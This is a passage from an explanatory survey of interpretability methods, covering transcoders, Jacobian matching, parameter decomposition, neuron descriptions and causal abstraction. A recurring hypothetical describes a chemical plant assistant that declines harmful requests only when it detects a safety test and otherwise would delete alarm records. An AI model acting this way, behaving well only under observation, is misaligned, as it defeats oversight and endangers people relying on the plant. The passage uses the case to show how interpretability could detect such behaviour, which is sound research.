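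They also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every unit in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one unit on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect (1 means the two rankings agree exactly). The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, so it shows that the graphs are fairly good at identifying which connections matter, but it shows less about whether they correctly describe what those connections do.

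In another test, the researchers made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the disagreement grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would therefore have led to one that responded less like the original model.

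Some of the successful tests were also easy to pass. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one unit on another will almost certainly agree with the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. Only the effects further along the chain really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually perturbed whole groups of units, picked the layer range with the largest effect, and often had to push units to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

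Even the addition result doesn't settle which method the model uses. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain units that each act like a lookup-table entry for a particular combination of inputs. These units may match the model's answer on each prompt but split up a structure that all the prompts share.

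### A unit that memorises an input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can acquire a mechanism that the network lacks. The network computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most inputs in the training data are random vectors in which each coordinate is either zero or a number between $-1$ and $1$. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the network's own neurons. But when 5% of the data consists of the same point,

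$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots),$$

the transcoder learns an additional unit that responds specifically to $p$ and outputs $p$. The network treats $p$ like any other input.

The sparsity penalty causes this memorisation, because a faithful transcoder needs three active units to process $p$ and a memorising one needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the penalty's strength and the frequency of the repeated point.

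A simple version of the memorising unit is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)\,p.$$

At $p$, the dot product is 3, so $f(p) = p$, which is exactly right. The unit rarely affects other data, because it activates only when the first three inputs sum to more than 2. If each input is nonzero 10% of the time, this happens on about 1 random vector in 48,000.

If the first input is set to 0, the dot product falls to 2, $f$ outputs zero, and all three outputs become 0. The real network loses only the first output and still gives $(0, 1, 1)$. In a trained transcoder, other units might restore some of what is missing, but Olah found that the units for these three coordinates had rotated so that they did not respond to $p$. Anyone using $f$ to explain what happens at $p$ would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

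Something similar could happen with the chemical plant's assistant. Suppose one published safety test appears many times in the transcoder's training text. The transcoder might learn a single unit that recognises the whole test and writes the direction for refusal. The attribution graph would suggest that the assistant follows the test rule, even if it had only detected harm. If someone reworded the test, the unit would switch off, but the assistant would still refuse.

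Olah notes that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the network because it has to reproduce the network's state after each layer. It cannot run a long alternative procedure and agree only at the end. End-to-end training on the output alone removes this constraint. Similarly, two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but if they must also have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. The toy example has only one step, however, and the transcoder still diverges. Matching every step on the training data therefore narrows the possible mechanisms without identifying the right one.

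### Comparing Jacobians

The outputs at $p$ cannot reveal the problem, but the way they respond to small changes can. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the network and the memorising unit have the Jacobians

$$J_{\mathrm{abs}}(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_f(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

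The diagonal matrix shows that each output depends only on its own input. In the block of ones, every output depends on all three inputs, so removing one input removed everything.

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons of their output weights times their input weights. It stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. Olah therefore regards it as a natural way to compare mechanisms within a single layer. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the difference during training:

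$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{T}}\,v\|_2^2.$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, the left side sums the squared differences over all entries, and $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Training can use the right side to estimate the penalty from a few sampled vectors instead of computing whole matrices. In the example, the output error at $p$ is 0 but the penalty is 6, 1 for each off-diagonal entry. In Olah's experiment, adding the penalty removed the memorising unit, though some of the remaining units were still slightly rotated.

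A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without changing its mechanism. Suppose it keeps $f$ and adds a unit that computes $0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ and subtracts the result from the second and third outputs. At $p$ this lowers those outputs by only 0.0001, but it lowers their slopes with respect to $x_1$ by 1. Two more such units, for $x_2$ and $x_3$, turn the block of ones into the correct diagonal. The new units are so weakly active that they add very little to an ordinary sparsity penalty. Setting the first input to 0 still removes all three outputs. Olah observed transcoders using this general trick, with large weights and very negative biases, and found that a penalty closer to counting the active units helped.

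A perfect match to the Jacobian would not be desirable in a real network either. Under superposition, a feature may be spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When that feature is active, the Jacobian has one strong component for it and roughly nine weak ones for the other things those neurons do. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would copy the interference from the weak ones along with the computation.

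In practice, transcoders are far from a perfect match for the MLPs they replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of a published transcoder and the MLP it replaced in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. It is hard to say how bad this is because nobody knows what score a faithful but sparse transcoder should get.

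### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers can avoid introducing a foreign mechanism if they look for the explanation in the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed decomposing the weights into simple parts that add up to the originals, with only a few parts needed on any input. A few months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, described that first method as impractical because of its cost and its sensitivity to settings, and offered a cheaper one. The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, working mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

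$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where each part reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder.

The requirement that the parts sum to the original weights is weak, because any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each training input has its own part, which produces the right output on that input by itself. One more part makes the total equal the original weights. Together they form a lookup table that reproduces the model's outputs perfectly but doesn't explain how the model computes them.

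To exclude such cases, the method trains a further network to estimate how important each part is at each token. Parts with an importance of zero must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Training checks random combinations and uses an optimiser to search for those that change the output most. The lookup table fails this test because leaving on some of the parts meant for other inputs ruins the output.

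Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. The table shows the model's loss when it runs on the parts without the remainder. The last column shows what fraction of the way through training the original model reached the same loss.

| Parts left on | Loss | Share of training |
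|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The damage was much greater when the optimiser chose what to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are essential. The researchers expect to do better, but they don't want complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are normally irrelevant. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

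Even an imperfect search exposes explanations that are too small. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Fourteen parts reproduced this prediction when all the others were off, but they failed completely when the optimiser could choose how much of each other part to leave on. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "u", the graph that held up under this test had 162 parts. A circuit tested only by removing everything else at once might be incomplete in the same way.

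Some evidence suggests that the parts do not merely memorise narrow cases. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the decomposition still used between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders given larger dictionaries used almost all of the extra units. At a given sparsity, the decomposition also raised the loss less than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives.

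The researchers also edited a part by hand to make the model predict the "o" of a surprised face after the eyes of an emoticon. The edit worked, which supports their account of what the part does. However, they acknowledge choosing a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. More fundamentally, a list of the parts in use does not explain how they interact through the nonlinear functions. Their attribution graphs also cannot produce an output without the original model.

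### Using the network's own neurons

The simplest way to keep the original mechanism is to study the neurons themselves, which researchers had largely given up on because so many seemed polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often learn copies of individual neurons. They searched 13 published transcoders for units whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these copies accounted for around half of all unit activity.

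The copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the original computation. In Gemma 3 4B, the copies alone had a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while the remaining units reached only about 0.05. The researchers also retrained transcoders from different random starting points. In most configurations, most of the units that reappeared were copies of neurons. In a transcoder with a million units, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 from counting each neuron in the layer twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. The training procedure may cause part of this instability, since in one common design many of the other units barely moved from their random starting values.

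As substitutes for the MLPs, the strongest neurons did worse than transcoders until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed activations less accurately. Which explanation looks better therefore depends on the measure, although the added map is not part of the original network. Transcoders were also better at isolating specific concepts. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases separately. They tested faithfulness only with Jacobians, which describe the effects of small changes, and did not compare responses to larger interventions.

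Goodfire went further in two publications in late 2026. In one, an informal essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He thinks neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts usually started with one concept and spread to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

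*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a roughly correct description would often be enough to rule it out. The researchers also ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This result is the best evidence of the three because it tests the descriptions by their effect on the model.

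With the exponent of $-0.05$ used earlier, the 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing over 40% of the training compute. Because it is an average, it could also hide damage on rare inputs, such as those with the plant's maintenance code.

The blogger testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the paper's results depend on the texts Goodfire used. Neurons are real parts of the network, so using them avoids the risk that a substitute computes something else, but a description based on familiar text may still be wrong about unfamiliar text. The blogger asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and proposes judging any such explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

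## Interchange interventions and exact causal abstraction

Descriptions of single neurons don't show which algorithm the neurons carry out together. In research on causal abstraction, a researcher first writes down a small procedure that could explain the behaviour, then states which parts of the network correspond to its steps, and makes matching changes to both to check whether they still agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". In the exact version of the theory, a procedure either is an abstraction of the network or is not, with no partial scores.

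### Two causal models of one task

A causal model has variables, possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. Neural networks and short programs both fit this definition. In a neural network, the variables are neurons and the mechanisms are weighted sums followed by nonlinear functions. Running a model on an input means setting the input variables and computing the rest in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and later mechanisms use that value.

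Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, explain the theory with the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if the first two shapes and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

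$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2],$$

where square brackets give True if the statement inside them holds. On the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), $Y_1$ is True and $Y_2$ is False, so the output $Z$ is False. This algorithm is the high-level model, the proposed explanation.

The low-level model is a network with handcrafted weights. A simplified version, following Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, takes one number per shape, say 0 for a triangle, 1 for a square and 3 for a pentagon. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

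$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is the distance between the first two shapes, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ is the distance between the last two. A second hidden layer of four neurons combines them, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big).$$

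The network's answer is True when $y = 0$ and False when $y$ is positive. If only one pair is unequal, $y$ is 0.01 times its distance, which is positive. If both pairs are unequal, the subtracted term is larger and $y = 0$.

An alignment map connects the two models by assigning each high-level variable its own set of neurons, with no overlaps, and a function that translates the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. Here $Y_1$ gets $h_1$ and $h_2$. The state $(0, 0)$ translates as True, and the other states that two shapes can produce, such as $(1, 0)$, translate as False. $Y_2$ gets $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, and the inputs and outputs correspond directly. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, so the map leaves it out. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any alignment consists of dropping some variables, grouping others and merging some of their values.

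### Intervene, then translate

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. The alignment gives a function $\tau$, which translates complete states of the network, and a function $\omega$, which translates interventions on it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. One can intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the state it ends in. Or one can translate the intervention first, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both routes must lead to the same values for all the high-level variables, including the intermediate ones. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes.

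*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced this condition as "exact transformation". According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024), the motivating example was that studies had found higher total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have different effects. Suppose one diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL. Both translate into the same intervention on the total, but the first raises the risk and the second lowers it, so no model whose only cause is total cholesterol can satisfy the condition.

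*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) sums up the requirement as interventions and transformations commuting. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) criticised the original version, which allowed for random variables, because a convenient choice of probabilities could hide a mismatch between two models, and they defined a series of stricter relations. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as the strongest of these and as especially useful for AI models. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which $\tau$ and $\omega$ both come from an alignment that groups low-level variables, as in the example with shapes. The handcrafted network is deterministic, so the problem with probabilities does not arise there.

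### Swapping in a state from another input

Neurons can take any real value, and most interventions on them have no clear translation into the algorithm. For instance, no two shapes set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 5, because at least one of the two neurons is always zero. If someone intervenes to create that state, the alignment doesn't determine whether it counts as an equal pair. Geiger and colleagues therefore made interchange interventions central when they began applying the theory to neural networks, in work published in 2020 and 2021. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while setting some variables to the values they take on another input, the source. Because those values come from a real run, the matching intervention on the algorithm uses the values its own variables take on the same source.

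Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). In the algorithm, $Y_1$ is False on the source. Putting that value into the base run makes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ both False, so the output changes from False to True. In the network, the source gives $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 0)$. Copying these values into the base run makes $d_1$ and $d_2$ both 1, and $y$ falls from 0.01 to 0. The network's answer also changes to True, even though its input still starts with two triangles.

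Three shapes in four places give $3^4 = 81$ inputs. For each of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ interventions with one base and one source. Setting both variables at once, each from its own source, adds another $81^3 = 531{,}441$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues published code that checks their handcrafted network, which uses two numbers per shape, against the algorithm. The condition holds on every intervention.

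The half a million tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 49 states of the first hidden layer, all of which the 81 ordinary inputs already produce. In the simplified network, each pair of shapes can put its neurons in only seven states, one shared by all the equal pairs and one for each of the six ordered unequal pairs. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend only on the first two shapes, copying them from a source input has the same effect on the output as replacing those two shapes with the source's. The interventions do add evidence about where the network keeps information about the first pair. If it had kept that information in other neurons, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ would have left the answer unchanged.

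### A rival that stores the pair

Consider a different explanation of the same network, in which the intermediate variable holds the first pair itself:

$$P = (x_1, x_2), \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = \big[[p_1 = p_2] = Y_2\big].$$

This rival checks whether the first two shapes are equal only in the last step. It gives the right output on all 81 inputs, and if $P$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$, it also matches the network's output after every interchange intervention. Copying a pair from the source into $P$ and then comparing its members gives the same answer as copying the result of the comparison.

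The rival nevertheless fails the definition, because no translation from the network's state to a value of $P$ is correct on every input. Two triangles, two squares and two pentagons all produce the state $(0, 0)$. If that state translates as "two triangles", the translation gives the wrong value of $P$ on an input that begins with two squares, and any other fixed translation fails on some other input. *Causal Abstraction* briefly notes that the abstraction relation does not hold if two inputs produce the same internal state but different high-level values.

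Agreement on outputs is therefore too weak a test of an explanation, even when it holds for every possible interchange intervention. The full definition excludes the rival only because it also compares intermediate states. In practice, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's and the explanation's outputs agree, and the rival would have an IIA of 100%. A researcher could detect the problem here without intervening, because the activations show that two triangles and two squares leave the same state.

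Exact abstraction rules out explanations that draw distinctions the aligned neurons do not preserve, but an explanation can still ignore distinctions that they do preserve. Suppose a second network copies all four shapes into its hidden layer and compares them only in later layers. The equality algorithm is still an exact abstraction of this network, with $Y_1$ aligned to the stored copies of the first two shapes. If a stored pair is translated as True when its members are equal and as False otherwise, the diagram commutes for every interchange intervention. A researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the hidden layer computes the equality.

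### Learning a rotation

The handcrafted network keeps its two intermediate variables in separate neurons, but trained networks seldom do, because many of their neurons are polysemantic. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for True and 0 for False, its two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive.

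On the base (False, True) the hidden state is $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and on the source (True, True) it is $(0.60, 1.28)$. In an algorithm with one variable for each input, copying the first variable from the source changes the output to True. But copying $h_1$ in the network gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the network still outputs False. Someone who tested only whole neurons would conclude that the network does not implement the algorithm.

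The result changes if one first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, which turns them into $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Copying the first coordinate now gives $(1, 1)$. Rotating that forward again produces $(0.60, 1.28)$, and the sum $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$ is positive, as predicted. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this operation a distributed interchange intervention. For base activation $h_b$, source activation $h_s$ and rotation matrix $R$, it sets the activation to

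$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. Those coordinates span a subspace of the activation space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the whole procedure as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation $R$ by gradient descent. The researcher draws a base and one or more sources, and uses the algorithm to compute what the output should be after the swap. The network then runs with the distributed intervention, and training adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's output more likely, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher also has to choose the size of each subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025),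 which uses DAS to look for number variables in networks, trains separately with several sizes and keeps the best result.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. In its first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables that gave an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the same interventions used to train the rotation, so they don't measure how well the alignments generalize to new inputs.

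They also checked whether the network might be storing the objects and comparing them later. They kept the subspace for the first equality fixed and learned another rotation inside it to try to isolate the identity of the first object. The IIA stayed at about 50%, so that subspace does not seem to hold the objects themselves.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model. The researchers had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment for this algorithm in the ninth layer. But the researchers could also split the subspace for entailment into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97%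 to 98%. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" containing two words rather than a representation of entailment. A perfect score therefore did not guarantee a correct description of what the layer represents.

### Two applications to language models

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply DAS to a large general-purpose language model. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that is now far behind the state of the art. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

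They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. Suppose the range is \$1.30 to \$8.55. The base item costs \$1.00, so the answer is no, and the source item costs \$3.50. If Alpaca has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, copying its value from the source should make the answer yes, because \$1.00 is below the upper limit. The table gives each algorithm's best IIA across the layers and positions they tried, with the approximate score of a random rotation for comparison.

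| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Price above lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Price above lower limit; price below upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four algorithms produce the same outputs, but the interventions distinguished them. The two that compare the price with a limit are compatible, since one leaves the upper comparison to the final step. Alpaca could still represent the range despite its low score. Wu and colleagues searched mainly from the first digit of the price onwards, after the limits had appeared in the prompt, so they would have missed a range represented at those earlier positions and retrieved by attention. They warn that failing to find a variable does not prove it is absent.

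The alignments also held up under changes that should not affect the algorithm. A rotation learned with the range \$5.49 to \$8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range \$2.51 to \$5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best score for the two-comparison algorithm only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83.

In a later study described by Geiger, Harding and Icard, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such variables to predict when a model will be right. Their tests included variants of the price task with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Locating the variables, again with only linear maps, helped predict the model's behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. This result is more useful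 than another high score on familiar prompts because it relates the explanation to cases the researchers had not used to find it.

### Other methods as special cases

*Causal Abstraction* argues that most methods in mechanistic interpretability test some high-level model, though often a very small one.

| Method | High-level model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input | Input and output | Everything inside the network |
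| Mediation analysis by patching | Input, one component, output | How the component's values encode concepts |
| Ablation and circuit tests | Input, output, and a switch for whether the parts are removed | The values a concept can take |
| Causal scrubbing | The same switch, applied to random replacements | Interventions on the hypothesis itself |
| Sparse autoencoder with zero error | The network in new coordinates | Any algorithm that uses them |

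Ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how, because the corresponding high-level model has no variable for the concept. Causal scrubbing starts from a detailed hypothesis but never computes what would happen if one of the hypothesis's variables had a different value. Steering also fits the causal abstraction framework, with the added vector as the intervention. The vector can push activations in a direction along which they otherwise never vary. An interchange intervention on that direction would change nothing, so steering may show how to control a network without showing how it normally reaches its answers.

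Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any one-to-one rewriting of a model's states is an exact transformation of the model, once the mechanisms and interventions are rewritten to match. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructed every activation perfectly would supply such a rewriting, but so would a random rotation. Zero reconstruction error therefore guarantees that no information has been lost, but researchers still have to find the algorithm by other means. To test for causal abstraction, they have to name the variables, say how each depends on the others, and predict what the network will do when its states are combined in ways that may never occur in ordinary use.

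In the example of the assistant at the chemical plant, the test rule has a variable for whether the situation is a test, and the harm rule does not. The researcher uses a harmful request that the assistant recognises as a test as the base, and one that it takes to be real as the source. The researcher then copies only the state aligned with the test variable from the source run into the base run. The test rule predicts that the assistant will now delete the alarm records, while the harm rule predicts that it will still decline.

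The experiment needs at least one source input that the assistant takes to be real. If the assistant recognises every input as a safety test, the harm rule could be an exact abstraction of the assistant even though the assistant follows the test rule.

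## Approximate causal abstraction

Under the exact definition, even one failed interchange intervention disqualifies an explanation. Trained networks almost never meet that standard. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives two reasons: training is an approximate process whose results vary, and even good networks make mistakes. The paper's best model, a version of BERT, correctly judged whether one sentence follows from another in 88.5% of new examples. An algorithm that solves the task perfectly would give different answers from this model on the other 11.5%, even without interventions.

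In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that high-level models are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases, but people can still use it to predict how a gas will respond to heating. An approximate explanation of a network could be useful in the same way if researchers can measure how wrong it is. There are several reasonable measures, and they can rank the same explanations differently.

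### Three choices

Geiger and colleagues turn the exact condition into a score. In the same notation as before, it summarises how closely intervening and then translating matches translating and then intervening:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

The researcher has to choose a measure $\mathrm{Sim}$ of the similarity or distance between two high-level states, a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over the interventions to test, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average, that combines the results into one number.

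Their example is a system that adds two whole numbers. The explanation rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding, and its result is compared with the system's sum, also rounded down to a multiple of ten. For 21 + 35, both give 50. For 27 + 35, the system's sum of 62 rounds down to 60, but the explanation still gives 50. The two results differ by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average distance is 4.5. With the same interventions, the share of exact agreement is 55% and the largest distance is 10. If the researcher tests only multiples of ten, the explanation is perfect on all three measures.

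Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case in which the similarity is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\mathrm{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big].$$

If the base and source inputs are always the same, swapping a state changes nothing, and IIA is just the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the calculation uses only the high-level model's output, which is why the rival explanation of the shapes network could have an IIA of 100%.

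The distribution $\mathbb{P}$ also affects how impressive a score is, because many swaps should leave the output unchanged. In the task with shapes, two random shapes are equal one time in three, so $Y_1$ has the same value for the base and the source in $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 5/9$ of cases. A researcher who aligned $Y_1$ with neurons that had no effect on the output would still get an IIA of 56%.

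The baseline can be much higher. Suppose the chemical plant's assistant follows the test rule, and 95% of the harmful requests in a researcher's sample come from tests. Aligning the test variable with irrelevant neurons would then give an IIA of $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* deals with this by identifying "impactful" pairs, for which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output. The irrelevant neurons would score zero on those pairs.

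### Average and worst case

Beckers and colleagues use the largest distance instead of the average. Leaving out a detail about how the inputs of the two models correspond, their measure is

$$d(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{H}) = \max_{i,\,x}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i, x)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}, x)\big),$$

where $x$ ranges over all inputs and $i$ over all allowed interventions. If $d$ is at most $\alpha$, the explanation's predictions are never off by more than $\alpha$. The distance is zero exactly when the explanation is an exact abstraction. For systems with random inputs, Beckers and colleagues also define an intermediate version, which averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention.

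Suppose three explanations predict the probability that the assistant will delete the alarm records, under 100 equally common interventions. Explanation A is always off by 0.01. Explanation B is completely wrong on 1% of inputs under every intervention, and right on the rest. Explanation C is completely wrong about one intervention and right about the other 99.

| Explanation | Average error | Worst intervention, averaged over inputs | Largest error |
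|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

All three would predict the average result of a random intervention equally well. But if the intervention C gets wrong is switching off the state that marks a test, C is useless for predicting what the assistant will do when it no longer recognises a test. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose the measure for reasons like this, and note that safety may require an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs but only approximately faithful on others.

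The maximum has drawbacks too. When the only outputs are "delete" and "decline", and a disagreement counts as 1, a single failure makes the maximum error 1, so the worst-case measure is as strict about outputs as the exact definition. The maximum can also depend on cases that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, which nobody who sets a thermostat intends. They therefore also define a version of the measure that weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its likelihood.

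They also show that a bound on the error at one level doesn't always carry over to the other. If an algorithm exactly abstracts a network, then a second algorithm within $\alpha$ of the first is an approximate abstraction of the network with the same $\alpha$. But suppose a researcher first approximates the network, for example by splicing in SAE reconstructions, and then finds an algorithm that exactly abstracts the approximation. A small distance between the two networks' activations doesn't guarantee a small distance between high-level states.

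### How many tests

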